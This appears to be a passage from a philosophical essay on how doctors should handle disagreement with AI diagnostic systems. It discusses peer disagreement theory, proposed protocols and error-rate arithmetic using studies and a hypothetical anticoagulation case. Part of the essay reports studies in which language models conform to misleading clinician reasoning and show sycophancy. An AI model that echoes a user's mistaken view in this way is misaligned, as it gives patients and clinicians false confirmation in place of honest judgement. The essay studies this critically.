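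The equal weight view does not require people to take every answer seriously. If the friend in the restaurant says that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, the first diner can reject that answer. Comparing a share with the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend has evidently not made that comparison. A sonographer could likewise dismiss a software estimate that put a pregnancy at 60 weeks, since pregnancies last about 40.

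### Standing firm on the evidence

Kelly, the main opponent of the equal weight view, accepts in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the view looks right for measuring instruments. If two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, neither owner has any reason to prefer their own. But the owners have only the two readings, whereas people who disagree about a body of evidence can still examine that evidence.

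Kelly imagines two people who study the same evidence for a hypothesis. One gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. Suppose, however, that the evidence in fact makes the hypothesis unlikely, and 0.2 was the correct response. The person who got it right may have to move a little, but it seems implausible that they should move as far as the person who got it wrong. Kelly objects that on the equal weight view, facts about what people believe have "completely swamped" the evidence they started with.

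Kelly also argues that the equal weight view makes rational belief too easy to acquire. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.3, but two careless peers arrive at 0.7 and 0.9, then meet and split the difference at 0.8. On this view, their confidence is now reasonable, although neither had good grounds for it before they met and all they have learned since is each other's mistaken opinion.

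Kelly calls the alternative the Total Evidence View. On this view, what it is reasonable to believe after a disagreement depends on both the original evidence and how each person responded to it. Those responses are higher-order evidence, which *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) defines as evidence about the reliability of one's evidence or reasoning. It adds that the content of a disagreement can also be evidence. A radiologist learns something from the fact that a colleague disagrees, and more from hearing that the colleague thinks a small vessel branches off the tip of the bulge.

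Kelly argues persuasively that the evidence should still count, but this is hard to act on because a person who misread it usually feels as sure as one who read it correctly. The practical advice for a doctor is to examine the patient or the scan again. Christensen could agree, since another examination can reveal something that neither party had considered.

### Equal confidence and superior accuracy

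Grote and Berens (2020) brought this debate to medical AI in *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare*. In their example, a dermatologist and an algorithm classify a possible skin cancer differently, with similar confidence. Because the algorithm is opaque, the dermatologist cannot tell how much weight to give its output. They write that there is "very little that the clinician might do on epistemic grounds" to settle the matter. It is unclear whether she should wake her superior for another opinion, or whether the superior would be rightly annoyed because the algorithm had supplied a clear diagnosis.

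According to Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Grote and Berens think it would seem reasonable for a dermatologist to defer to an algorithm that reaches a different conclusion. Their reason is that developers probably trained and validated the algorithm on the opinions of several expert clinicians, and a panel of experts is usually more reliable than one doctor. This gives the dermatologist some reason to trust the algorithm. But it may also have learned the experts' mistakes, and a dermatologist with the same training may make them too.

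Equal confidence is also a poor sign of equal reliability. When a network outputs "melanoma, 0.83", only testing can show whether it is right 83% of the time when it gives that figure. Doctors' confidence can be just as misleading, as the skin-lesion experiment showed.

Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that a general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI image should adopt an expert's opinion, because the expert knows more and is more reliable. If an AI system outperforms the expert in all the same ways, they argue, the expert should adopt the system's verdict for the same reason. They call this an epistemic obligation, meaning that it concerns what the doctor ought to believe.

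Bjerring and Busch mainly argue that a doctor's obligation to follow a superior black-box system conflicts with patient-centred medicine, because a doctor who follows one will be unable to share with patients the reasons they need for an informed decision. They also allow that other considerations might override the obligation, such as practical know-how that nobody can encode in a system or a patient's right to refuse AI-assisted diagnosis.

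The system Bjerring and Busch describe is a guru in Elga's terms, and clinicians should defer to such a system if it exists. But their own evidence shows how much they are assuming. They cite a system for retinal disease whose referral recommendations had an error rate of 5.5%, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. The gap between the system and clinicians shrank considerably when the clinicians could also use the patient's history and notes, as they do in ordinary practice. Bjerring and Busch set this problem aside by assuming that future systems will have more information than any human expert. Until that is true of a particular system, a doctor who simply adopts its output may be ignoring evidence that would have changed it.

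Pozzi and colleagues illustrate this objection with an imaginary system that recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung. The doctor would rather monitor the patient, who is stable and has described bad experiences with these drugs. The system can compare this patient with many similar ones, while the doctor has heard the patient's fears. The two draw on different information and are prone to different errors, so they don't meet the usual definition of peers even if they perform equally well. Pozzi and colleagues also doubt that the standards philosophers use to identify human peers, such as intelligence and freedom from bias, apply to software.

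### Kempt and Nagel's argument that the system is no peer

Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, begin with second opinions among doctors. A doctor must take as much care with a second opinion as with a first, and fully licensed physicians count as equals. The equal weight view therefore applies, so a contrary opinion should make the physician in charge less confident. That physician is still responsible for the final decision, and so must justify dismissing the second opinion.

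Two doctors can work out such a justification together by exchanging reasons. They can compare what they saw and how much weight each gave it, until one convinces the other or they agree they need another test. If the final diagnosis differs from one of their opinions, the physician in charge can explain why.

Kempt and Nagel argue that an AI system cannot disagree with a doctor as a peer because it does not give reasons. Doctors explain a diagnosis by citing evidence and medical theory, not by describing what happened in their brains. A tool such as LIME can list the features that most influenced an output, but the doctor has to supply the medical assumptions that turn the list into an argument, so the resulting reasons are partly the doctor's own.

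The system also does not respond to reasons. Whatever the physician argues, the output depends only on the data. The physician could adjust the system's settings until its output looked sensible, but they would then only be getting their own view back, which defeats the purpose of a second opinion.

On this argument, a conflict between a physician and a system cannot end in agreement, and the physician can only decide it in favour of one side. The system is therefore not a peer, and the burden of justification shifts to the physician. A physician who accepts the output adopts a diagnosis they cannot confirm, while one who rejects it overrules a generally accurate system without being able to show where it went wrong. Kempt and Nagel would have the physician consult a second doctor whenever such a conflict arises.

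Kempt and Nagel consider the objection, which they attribute to Braun and colleagues, that an AI system's output is simply more evidence for the physician to weigh, so the question of peerhood never arises. They reply that one could say the same about a colleague's opinion, yet physicians treat that as the assessment of an equal. This is not a strong reply, because one can consistently treat colleagues as equals and software as a source of evidence. Kempt and Nagel respond to appeals to the system's accuracy by arguing that a track record is a "global argument" that does not address the case in dispute.

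But the equal weight view doesn't require an exchange of reasons. Christensen's diner should start to doubt her answer as soon as her friend says $45, before either has explained their arithmetic. Christensen compares the diners to two watches of the same make that show times ten minutes apart, and watches can't give reasons. The friend's answer is worth heeding because of the friend's track record. Kempt and Nagel have shown that a doctor cannot hold a certain kind of conversation with the software, but not that the doctor may give its output less weight than its accuracy warrants.

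Kempt and Nagel offer an analogy in which a physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague gives a different diagnosis, but dies in an accident before the two can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say that the physician may not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. That may be right, but the physician would be foolish to remain as confident as before the colleague disagreed. Although the colleague can no longer explain the diagnosis, it is no less likely to be correct.

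The claim about the burden of justification is more secure. A physician whose diagnosis conflicts with an AI system's output needs a reason for whichever one they choose, and has no disagreeing colleague to help find it.

### The physician's authority

Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, considers how this affects the physician's epistemic authority, the expertise-based standing that leads patients to believe a physician. Funer thinks that expertise involves more than knowing facts. Medical statistics describe groups, and any given patient may be an exception, so the physician interprets the statistics using a wider understanding of medicine and of the patient. Patients can test the physician's authority by asking for reasons and judging whether the answers are consistent and sensible, even if they can't follow every detail.

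When an opaque output contradicts the physician, Funer sees a stalemate between the physician's reasons and the system's accuracy. A physician who adopts the output loses authority on that question, since their own knowledge did not help them interpret it, and they cannot take responsibility for the recommendation. Asking the patient to choose does not resolve this, and *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* agrees that patients cannot reasonably decide between "rival epistemic authorities" when they are not equipped to assess either. Funer would still allow opaque systems for narrowly medical decisions, but thinks physicians need more insight into an output as the consequences for the patient's life become more serious.

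Funer is right that the physician loses something. A radiologist who orders an angiogram only because of the software's mark cannot say what is wrong with the artery. But they can still judge how reliable the mark is, whether the test is worth its risks and what to do with the result. Physicians do the same with blood tests they could not carry out themselves. The stalemate is also less complete than Funer suggests, because people who know how often the physician and the system are each wrong can use those error rates to compare the two opinions.

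### Language models that answer objections

Kempt and Nagel's description still fits the aneurysm software, which cannot respond if a radiologist objects to a mark, but it no longer fits language models. If a doctor objects that a patient with a suspected infection has no fever, a model may reply that older people often have infections without a fever, or it may change its diagnosis. This looks very much like the exchange that Kempt and Nagel expect of peers.

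Whether the reply contains reasons depends on what the doctor wants from it. A fact that bears on the diagnosis is a reason, regardless of how the model came to state it. The doctor can check that older people may have infections without fever and repeat this to a colleague, even if it played no part in the model's calculation. The reply is much less useful if the doctor wants to know why the model gave its diagnosis, because the reasons models write often don't reflect how they reached their answers.

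A peer must also respond to the quality of an objection. A colleague who gives way to every objection, or to none, is not responding to reasons. So the way to test a model is to give it good and bad objections and see whether it changes its answer only for the good ones.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published hospital cases to eight language models in 21 configurations. Each model listed possible diagnoses from the case alone, then did so again after seeing a clinician's reasoning and being told to conduct its own analysis. When an expert clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than before. When the clinician's list omitted it, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14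 of the 21 configurations.

The expert's reasoning may have had a larger effect because the models responded to its quality, or because the expert's list contained the answer and the models copied it. Lopez and colleagues think that both copying and better reasoning contributed, and say that the two are hard to separate.

They also had a simulated clinician challenge the models' diagnoses over several turns. Some models conformed readily, others were dogmatic, and misleading arguments remained a problem even for otherwise resilient models. The models also differed widely in the simpler experiment. After seeing misleading reasoning, GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis 29.8 points less often, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting did no worse than before. GPT-5's rate fell by 10.4 points without extra reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points on its higher reasoning settings. We can therefore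 no longer assume that AI systems cannot respond to reasons, but winning an argument with one doesn't prove that a doctor is right.

The order of the conversation also matters. The models shared at least three diagnoses with the expert's list in 65.8% of runs before they saw it and in 93.5% afterwards, an effect Lopez and colleagues call "content steering". A doctor who wants an independent second opinion from a language model should therefore ask for its diagnosis before revealing their own, and argue with it afterwards.

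A language model that reliably distinguished good objections from bad ones would meet Kempt and Nagel's conditions about reasons. It still could not share responsibility for the diagnosis, as they also expect a second doctor to do. This limitation affects who must answer for a mistake, but not the probability that the patient is ill.

### Weighing the two opinions by their error rates

Suppose a patient belongs to a group in which 10% have a certain disease. An AI system detects 90% of cases and clears 90% of patients without the disease. A doctor detects 85% and clears 90%. Their overall accuracy is almost equal, at 90% for the system and 89.5% for the doctor. The system flags the patient, and the doctor finds no disease.

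Assume for now that their errors are independent. This means that the system is no more likely to miss an ill patient whom the doctor also misses, and no more likely to flag a healthy patient whom the doctor also wrongly suspects. The odds of disease are 1 to 9 before anyone gives an opinion. The system flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, so its alarm multiplies the odds by nine. The doctor clears 15% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones, so the doctor's opinion divides the odds by six:

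odds of disease = 1/9 × (0.90 / 0.10) × (0.15 / 0.90) = 1/6

Odds of 1 to 6 are a probability of about 14%, which is close to the patient's initial risk because the two opinions nearly cancel out.

Suppose the system clears 99% of healthy patients instead of 90%, and nothing else changes. Its alarm then multiplies the odds of illness by 90, so the final odds are 10 to 6, or a probability of about 63%. The doctor's skill and opinion are the same as before, but the patient is now more likely to be ill than not.

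Averaging the two opinions would give the wrong answer in both cases. With the original system, the risk would be 50% based on the alarm alone and about 2% based on the doctor's opinion alone. The average is 26%, but the correct figure is 14%. With the better system, the average is 46% and the correct figure is 63%. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" in which a hospital might add the doctor's probabilities to the algorithm's and rescale the total, which gives the same average for a single yes-or-no diagnosis. When two opinions have independent errors, each adds information that the other lacks, and averaging loses some of it. Averaging can still be a sensible compromise between two people who have interpreted the same evidence. Supporters of the equal weight view need not average, however, and Christensen leaves open how far a person should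 revise their opinion.

The assumption that the system's and the doctor's errors are independent also matters. The table starts with 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom are ill, and counts only those whom the system flags and the doctor clears. The last two rows use invented amounts of overlap between those errors.

| System's specificity and pattern of errors | Ill | Healthy | Probability of disease |
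|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, independent errors | 135 | 810 | 14% |
| 99%, independent errors | 135 | 81 | 63% |
| 99%, doctor also misses 60 of the 100 ill patients the system misses | 90 | 81 | 53% |
| 99%, doctor also suspects 45 of the 90 healthy patients the system flags | 135 | 45 | 75% |

If the doctor and the system tend to miss the same ill patients, the system catches fewer of the patients the doctor misses, so an alarm that the doctor disputes is less likely to be right. If they tend to mistake the same healthy patients for ill ones, the doctor disputes fewer of the system's false alarms, so a disputed alarm is more likely to be right. Either pattern could arise when both read the same blurred image, or when the system learned from doctors' diagnoses. Sensitivity and specificity alone do not measure how much the errors overlap.

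A hospital can count how past disagreements turned out instead of guessing about the overlap. The Northwell study did this for aneurysms, and its figure of 54% for disputed marks already reflects any errors the software and the radiologists share. The radiologist treating the woman with headaches can use that figure without deciding whether the software is a peer.

The radiologist cannot then cite their first reading as a further reason to dismiss the mark, because the 54% already takes into account that a radiologist read the scan as normal. But a closer look at the artery can give them a reason that applies to this patient. If the enlarged image shows a small vessel leaving from the tip of the bulge, the probability of an aneurysm falls well below 54%. The burden that Kempt and Nagel describe is much heavier for a ward doctor who disagrees with a risk score when the hospital has no record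 of past disagreements and the patient has no visible finding to re-examine.

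## Defer, overrule or ask another doctor

A clinician may know how often a system is right and still be unsure what to do when it contradicts them. Pozzi and colleagues find three procedures in the literature: defer to the system, overrule it or ask another doctor. Each gives the clinician a different defence if someone later questions the decision.

### A small clot in a patient who has bled before

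Pozzi and colleagues test the procedures on their imaginary 75-year-old patient, who arrives at the emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has a history of chronic kidney disease and bleeding from the gut. A CT scan shows a small clot in one of the lung's smaller arteries.

Nobody disputes that the patient has a clot in the lung, only how to manage it. Such clots can kill as many as 30% of patients who go untreated. But small clots in small arteries may not always need treatment, especially in people who bleed easily, and clinical guidelines leave the choice to the doctor. The system, PE-TER, recommends a full dose of anticoagulants (blood thinners), which stop clots from growing but make bleeding more likely. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, wants to give no drugs and watch the patient closely. A third option is a short course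 of anticoagulants, which has a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose.

Pozzi and colleagues stipulate that PE-TER performs about as well as human clinicians and that doctors have used it in routine care for more than five years. Dr Parker therefore can't dismiss it as unproven, but it also has no record of outperforming doctors like her.

### Deferring to the system

If Dr Parker defers to PE-TER, she prescribes the full dose and relies on its record to defend her decision. This is quick, and it may be enough if the record covers patients like hers. But if the patient bleeds, a colleague will ask why someone who had bled before received a drug that causes bleeding, and she won't be able to answer that by pointing to PE-TER's good results in other people.

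Pozzi and colleagues object that claims of AI outperforming doctors are often inflated, and that deference undervalues a clinician's trained instinct and what patients say about their illness. In their own case, Dr Parker can make a simpler objection that doesn't rely on instinct, which is that PE-TER compared the patient with the wrong group. They suppose that the comparison was with stable, otherwise healthy people who had done best on a full dose, but this patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding.

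Pozzi and colleagues also criticise the idea of authority that deference relies on. According to the philosopher Keren, an authority's opinion gives other people a reason to disregard the rest of the evidence. A doctor who treated PE-TER as an authority in this sense would have to ignore the patient's account of earlier treatment. Pozzi and colleagues make an exception for the few systems whose output can be used on its own, such as those that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs.

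The case for deferring to AI is stronger where researchers can count right and wrong answers. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA argued that where AI alone consistently outperforms doctors alone, it also outperforms doctors and AI together. If so, doctors who overrule such a system will on average make care worse, even when their reasons sound good.

### Overruling the system

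If Dr Parker overrules PE-TER, she monitors the patient and defends the decision with her own assessment. She can answer questions about that assessment, which gives her an advantage over a doctor who deferred. Many laws and professional guidelines protect a clinician's power to overrule AI, but Pozzi and colleagues complain that these rules leave the clinician to judge when overruling is necessary. A doctor who dislikes algorithms could use that power to reject good advice.

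Pozzi and colleagues use a theme park accident to illustrate the harm that overruling a computer system can do. Five people were seriously injured on the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, in England, after a person overruled its computerised safety system. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have hardly studied similar cases in medicine.

They also complain that treating overruling as all or nothing wastes what the system could contribute. PE-TER's advice might prompt Dr Parker to reconsider and choose the short course, which they describe as incorporating the recommendation instead of going against it. That could be a good decision, but it needs its own defence, because being halfway between two recommendations is no evidence that a treatment suits the patient. A short course exposes the patient to some risk of bleeding and may protect less well against new clots.

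### The rule of disagreement

Under Kempt and Nagel's proposed rule of disagreement, a second physician must give an opinion if an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts the initial diagnosis of the physician in charge. If the diagnoses match, the physician in charge may go ahead. The physician in charge makes the final decision either way.

The rule is meant to let physicians use AI as a check while leaving every conflict to people who can give reasons and take responsibility. Kempt and Nagel think an AI system, however good its record, is always in the same position as the colleague who died before explaining a dissenting diagnosis, so the physician has to consult another doctor. The physician can then defend the decision by saying that two doctors considered the evidence and discussed their reasons.

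Kempt and Nagel apply the rule to second opinions that patients, physicians and institutions request. When a patient asks for one, an AI system could review the evidence first, and the patient would need another physician only if the system disagreed with the first. This saves doctors' time, but patients often ask for a second opinion because they doubt their doctor. They may want to question another doctor, and the software's agreement is a poor substitute for that. Ploug and Holm (2022), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, defend a right to a second opinion when the diagnosis comes from AI. Such a right could help patients whose doctor and AI system agree, because the rule doesn't give them another physician.

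In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study, some highly experienced clinicians described using AI for a second opinion when they could not decide whether a lesion was melanoma. Participants differed on whether this was like asking an expert, a peer or a less expert colleague. Under the rule, the system's agreement would settle the decision. But an unsure physician has only a weak opinion, so the decision would rest mostly on the system.

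Institutions sometimes require a second opinion for every case, as in German breast cancer screening. If AI did this routine check, a second doctor would have to look only at mammograms on which the AI and the first doctor disagreed. This could save a lot of work, but it would remove a person who used to look at every image. At a hospital where only one doctor reads each scan, the same rule would add a check. Whether the rule makes patients safer therefore depends partly on the hospital's existing practice.

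The rule works only if physicians reach their own diagnosis before they see the system's. Otherwise they could adjust their diagnosis to match and never trigger the rule. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel suggest software that only reacts to a physician's diagnosis, along with an appeal to professional ethics. They accept that the rule gives up some of AI's speed, and they do not intend it for places without doctors.

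Pozzi and colleagues doubt that the rule would help Dr Parker, because clots in the lung need prompt treatment and finding another doctor takes time. This is not very convincing for a stable patient whose doctor plans to wait and watch, since a phone call might take ten minutes. Some of what Pozzi and colleagues recommend, such as repeating tests or referring the patient to a specialist, would take longer. Their better objection is that a second doctor can break a tie between two diagnoses, but might recommend a third treatment here, such as a drug that dissolves clots. Dr Parker would then have three opinions, and the rule doesn't include a way to choose between them.

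### Whether agreement needs a defence too

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, dispute the assumption that a physician has to justify a diagnosis further only when the second opinion differs. Two doctors can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and they find this out only by comparing their reasons. A doctor cannot compare reasons with an opaque system, whether it agrees or disagrees. Jongsma and Sand conclude that if opacity makes a second doctor necessary when the system disagrees, it also makes one necessary when the system agrees. A rule that requires a second doctor after a disagreement would then have to require one every time, and AI would make diagnosis slower instead of faster. They regard this as a considerable reason to reject the rule.

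In the Northwell aneurysm study, radiologists and software disagreed about roughly 142 of 3,856 scans. Only the software reported an aneurysm in 101 of these, and only the radiologist did in the other 41. Asking a second doctor only when the two disagreed would have required 142 second readings, while asking one about every scan would have required 3,856, or 27 times as many. The 142 readings would have corrected all 66 known mistakes by the radiologists, provided the second doctors were as good as the neuroradiologists whose verdicts the study treated as correct. Nobody knows how many aneurysms a second doctor would have found in the remaining scans.

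Jongsma and Sand are right that a physician needs a reason for a diagnosis even when the system agrees. But the physician can often supply that reason without a colleague. A radiologist who calls an artery normal can show what a normal artery looks like on the scan, and the software's agreement doesn't make this harder. Disagreement adds a problem, because at least one of the two answers must then be wrong or incomplete. Jongsma and Sand's argument also has no obvious stopping point. If agreement always called for another opinion, a second doctor who agreed would create the need for a third.

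They prefer making systems easier to understand and training doctors in continuing duties, such as noticing when a system's accuracy declines or its input data are poor. These measures would help whether the doctor and the system agree or disagree, but Dr Parker would still have to decide what to do this afternoon.

### When the doctor and the system are both wrong

The rule doesn't address cases where the doctor and the system agree. How much this matters depends on how often they agree on a wrong diagnosis. In *AI and XAI second opinion*, Rosenbacke and three co-authors call this false confirmation and say that such errors seem exceedingly difficult to detect.

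Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked eleven physicians to diagnose recurrent ear infections in children. They worked first alone, then with AI advice, then with explanations as well, and made 330 diagnoses in all. False confirmation, in which the AI agrees with a physician's mistake, accounted for more than two-thirds of the errors. Interviews during the task suggested that physicians trusted the system blindly in these cases. The study covered only eleven physicians and one condition, so the proportion could be very different elsewhere.

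A larger melanoma dataset gives a lower figure. In a published reply to Rosenbacke and two co-authors, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) sorted diagnoses made by 109 clinicians. The clinicians judged whether each skin lesion was a melanoma or a harmless mole, first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with a system that explained its answers. The table totals the counts from their reply.

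| First diagnosis and AI advice | Diagnoses | Wrong after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 853 | 58 |
| Clinician wrong, AI right | 359 | 160 |
| Clinician right, AI wrong | 146 | 64 |
| Both wrong | 150 | 131 |
| Total | 1,508 | 413 |

False confirmation produced 131 of the 413 final errors, or 32%. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, one side was right whenever the clinician and the system disagreed. The final diagnosis was still wrong in 44% of those cases, compared with 19% of the cases where they had agreed. This supports Kempt and Nagel's rule of sending disagreements to another doctor first. But 189 errors, almost half the total, occurred in cases of agreement, which nobody would look at again under the rule.

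In the study by Wies and colleagues, the clinicians and the system were both wrong in 150 cases, whereas statistically independent errors would have overlapped in about 100. The paper describes their correctness as independent because the clinicians gave their first diagnosis without advice, but that means only that neither influenced the other. Some lesions were probably hard for people and software alike. Cusacovich and colleagues found a similar overlap, since physicians often made the same mistakes as an AI assistant whose suggestions they could not see. Agreement between doctor and system is therefore weaker evidence than their separate accuracy figures would suggest.

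Language models can also give false confirmation by repeating a clinician's mistaken assumption. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* proposes safeguards as hypotheses for further research, including recording the clinician's and the model's opinions before sharing a suspected diagnosis, and asking the model to challenge the assumptions in the question. A doctor who had recorded both opinions this way could at least show that they were formed separately.

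### Meaningful disagreements

The rule of disagreement treats every conflict alike. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, first ask what caused the conflict. They imagine a physician using an AI system for three women who may have breast cancer. In the first case, the physician has copied the woman's earlier treatment wrongly from her file, and the system has the correct information. In the second, the system misreads the images and reports very advanced cancer in a woman with no complaints. The first conflict comes from a mistake and the second from a malfunction, and in both the physician should accept the judgment that is free of error. In the third, the system reports early cancer and the physician sees none, but neither has made an obvious error and the physician can appreciate how the system reached its result. Kempt and colleagues call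 this a meaningful disagreement.

Kempt and colleagues consider a disagreement meaningful if both positions are reasonable, the physician recognises the limits of their own knowledge, and the physician can understand how the system reached its suggestion. The physician need not see every calculation but must be able to interpret the output as an assessment of the evidence. Otherwise, the two positions can't be debated. Kempt and colleagues compare a system whose output can't be interpreted this way to a parrot, with which nobody can disagree because it doesn't represent the meaning of what it repeats.

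When a physician and an AI system meaningfully disagree, the physician may break the tie. Kempt and colleagues call this the physician's "prerogative to be wrong", and they base it on the fact that only the physician can be responsible for the outcome. The physician must still have reasons for rejecting a reasonable suggestion from the system, even if they are willing to take full responsibility for a mistake. Defending the decision therefore takes more than a right to overrule the system, but it doesn't require a second doctor.

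A physician often can't tell which kind of conflict they are in. The malfunction in the example is easy to spot because the woman has no symptoms of advanced cancer. If the system had misread the same images and reported early cancer, the physician might have mistaken the malfunction for a reasonable difference of opinion. A physician can also take a correct output for a malfunction because it is so opaque. Kempt and colleagues' scheme is therefore most useful as a list of checks. Before disputing the output, the physician should reread the file and check that the software received the right images.

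### Evidence, weight and values

Pozzi and colleagues sort disagreements between a doctor and an AI system by what they are about. The two may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or value the possible outcomes differently. Invented figures for Dr Parker's patient show how each difference can lead to the same conflict.

Suppose monitoring leaves the patient with a 3% risk of a serious clot and a 1% risk of a serious bleed. Dr Parker thinks a full dose would change these risks to 1% and 5%. If a clot and a bleed are equally bad, she can add up the risks for each option and choose the one with the lower total.

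| | Monitoring | Full dose | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Parker's view | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 5 = 6 | Monitoring |
| Risk of bleeding on full dose put at 2% | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Full dose |
| Clot counted as three times as bad as a bleed | 9 + 1 = 10 | 3 + 5 = 8 | Full dose |

PE-TER might give the 2% figure because it works mainly from the scan and lacks the record of earlier bleeding. In that case, the disagreement is about evidence, and Dr Parker can defend her decision by pointing to the missing record. She could also enter the record and see whether the recommendation changes.

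Or PE-TER might have the record but treat the earlier bleeding as minor. The disagreement is then about how much weight the bleeding should get, and Dr Parker has to argue that a previous bleed is more than a minor concern in someone with kidney disease, ideally by citing studies of similar patients. Explanatory opacity is a serious obstacle here because the same recommendation could come from a system that lacked the record or one that discounted it. Pozzi and colleagues add that the more kinds of evidence a system can use, the harder it is for the doctor to see how much weight each received.

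In the last row of the table, both sides accept the same probabilities, but PE-TER's calculation treats a clot as much worse than a bleed. Pozzi and colleagues point out that both are cautious, but about different dangers. With these figures, the full dose becomes the better choice once a clot counts as more than twice as bad as a bleed. No accuracy test can show whether a clot should count that heavily. The patient's view matters most, and this patient has already told Dr Parker of being worried about the risk of bleeding.

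The three kinds of disagreement can occur together, and Dr Parker may not be able to separate them completely. Distinguishing them is still useful because a second doctor would help more with some than with others. A colleague who knows the research on bleeding could settle a question of weight, but has no better claim than Dr Parker to decide how much the patient should fear a clot or a bleed.

### Choosing by relative accuracy

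A hospital could instead compare how accurate clinicians and the system are at a particular task, and decide in advance which should prevail. Under this approach, called performance-based allocation, clinicians would defer to the system where it is clearly more accurate and otherwise scrutinise its output.

The melanoma data show why deferring to the system is attractive. The clinicians would have made 509 errors if they had always kept their first diagnosis, and 296 if they had always adopted the system's answer. With its advice, they made 413. A second doctor who settled every disagreement would have needed to be right more than 71% of the time to make fewer than 296 errors. The clinicians' first diagnoses were right only 66% of the time across all the lesions, and the disputed lesions were probably harder than average. So for this task, the rule of disagreement might well have led to more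 errors than deferring. These totals count a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally serious, though few patients would see them that way.

The averages also hide differences between clinicians. Fifteen had been more accurate than the system when working alone, and their errors rose from 26 to 38 with its advice. Under performance-based allocation, they would have kept their own diagnoses. But Wies and colleagues selected these clinicians for doing well on about 14 lesions each, and some had probably been lucky. The group might have done worse the second time even without advice.

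Kempt and colleagues discuss a version in which the system proposes a diagnosis only if its confidence is well above the individual physician's success rate for that disease. They worry that physicians would become reluctant to propose rare diagnoses, because each contradiction would come with a reminder that the system usually does better.

Another version hides the system's answer when it is likely to be unreliable. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who diagnosed and treated hospital patients in a simulated task. Their accuracy was 66% without AI and 56% when they saw inaccurate predictions, and it recovered when the system withheld those predictions. Hiding bad advice can therefore prevent some harm, but the system has to detect which of its answers are unreliable. The ratings that Qazi and colleagues attached to ChatGPT's recommendations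 served a similar purpose and left the physician to decide on each one.

Deciding in advance whether the doctor or the AI should prevail can also waste good judgement. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, 21 endoscopists, working with and without AI, assessed 504 colonoscopy videos of lesions. They followed correct advice more readily than incorrect advice, apparently by judging in each case how reliable they and the system were. With AI, they performed better than either they or the AI did alone. A rule requiring them to defer to whichever was better on average would have eliminated this gain.

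*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) criticises the idea that people and AI can do better together. It argues that the idea relies on comparing accuracy after the fact and neglects everything else people want from working with AI. Performance-based allocation has the same weakness. It can help when a laboratory will later identify a lesion as melanoma or a mole, but it is of little help with Dr Parker's choice. Pozzi and colleagues note that accuracy is a less suitable measure for treatment recommendations, and no laboratory result will show whether this patient was right to fear bleeding more than another clot.

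Hospitals could make more modest use of relative accuracy by testing procedures instead of ranking doctors against software. *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* recommends measuring the combined performance of clinician and system, and notes that second opinions from fallible colleagues can still improve care. A hospital could compare a month in which a second radiologist reads every disputed scan with a month in which the first radiologist rereads them. The results would give its doctors a reason to follow one procedure over the other.

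### Defending a decision without a protocol

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol should govern every disagreement. The causes vary too much, and the doctor and the system may both be partly right or both be wrong. They also argue that disagreements don't always have to be resolved, because they can reveal real uncertainty and make a doctor more careful.

They fault the guidelines on overruling for not telling clinicians when to overrule, but their own advice to consider the context is no more specific. They acknowledge that explicit criteria still need to be worked out in future research. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma ask how doctors should tell harmless or productive disagreements from those that need resolving, but they don't offer a test.

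Their example shows why a physician may need a compromise. A 68-year-old has symptoms that could come from the heart or the stomach. The physician suspects the stomach and wants to arrange an outpatient appointment. The AI system flags a probable cardiac event and recommends immediate admission. The physician can remain uncertain about the cause but has to decide whether the patient goes home. Keeping the patient for a few hours to repeat the tests would be a reasonable compromise because it would produce new evidence.

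The arguments against a universal protocol do not rule out narrower ones. Since sending someone home with a heart attack is usually much worse than an unnecessary night in hospital, an emergency department could reasonably forbid doctors to discharge a patient after such a warning until they have repeated the tests or consulted a colleague. Rosenbacke makes a similar but more general proposal, in which the use of AI as a second opinion depends on the risk to patients and the accuracy of the system. A rule like this requires certain steps but doesn't specify whether to follow the doctor's judgment or the system's output. It could also cover cases where the two agree, for example by having a second doctor check a sample of the scans that both the radiologist and the software classified as normal.

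Dr Parker does not need a protocol to defend monitoring. She can say that the clot is small, that the patient is stable, has bled before and fears bleeding again, and that PE-TER's recommendation relied on evidence from healthier people. She can also say what would change her mind, such as worsening breathlessness or a larger clot on a repeat scan. A colleague could dispute any of these points. If she only had a feeling that PE-TER was wrong, that would be a good reason to phone a colleague before deciding.

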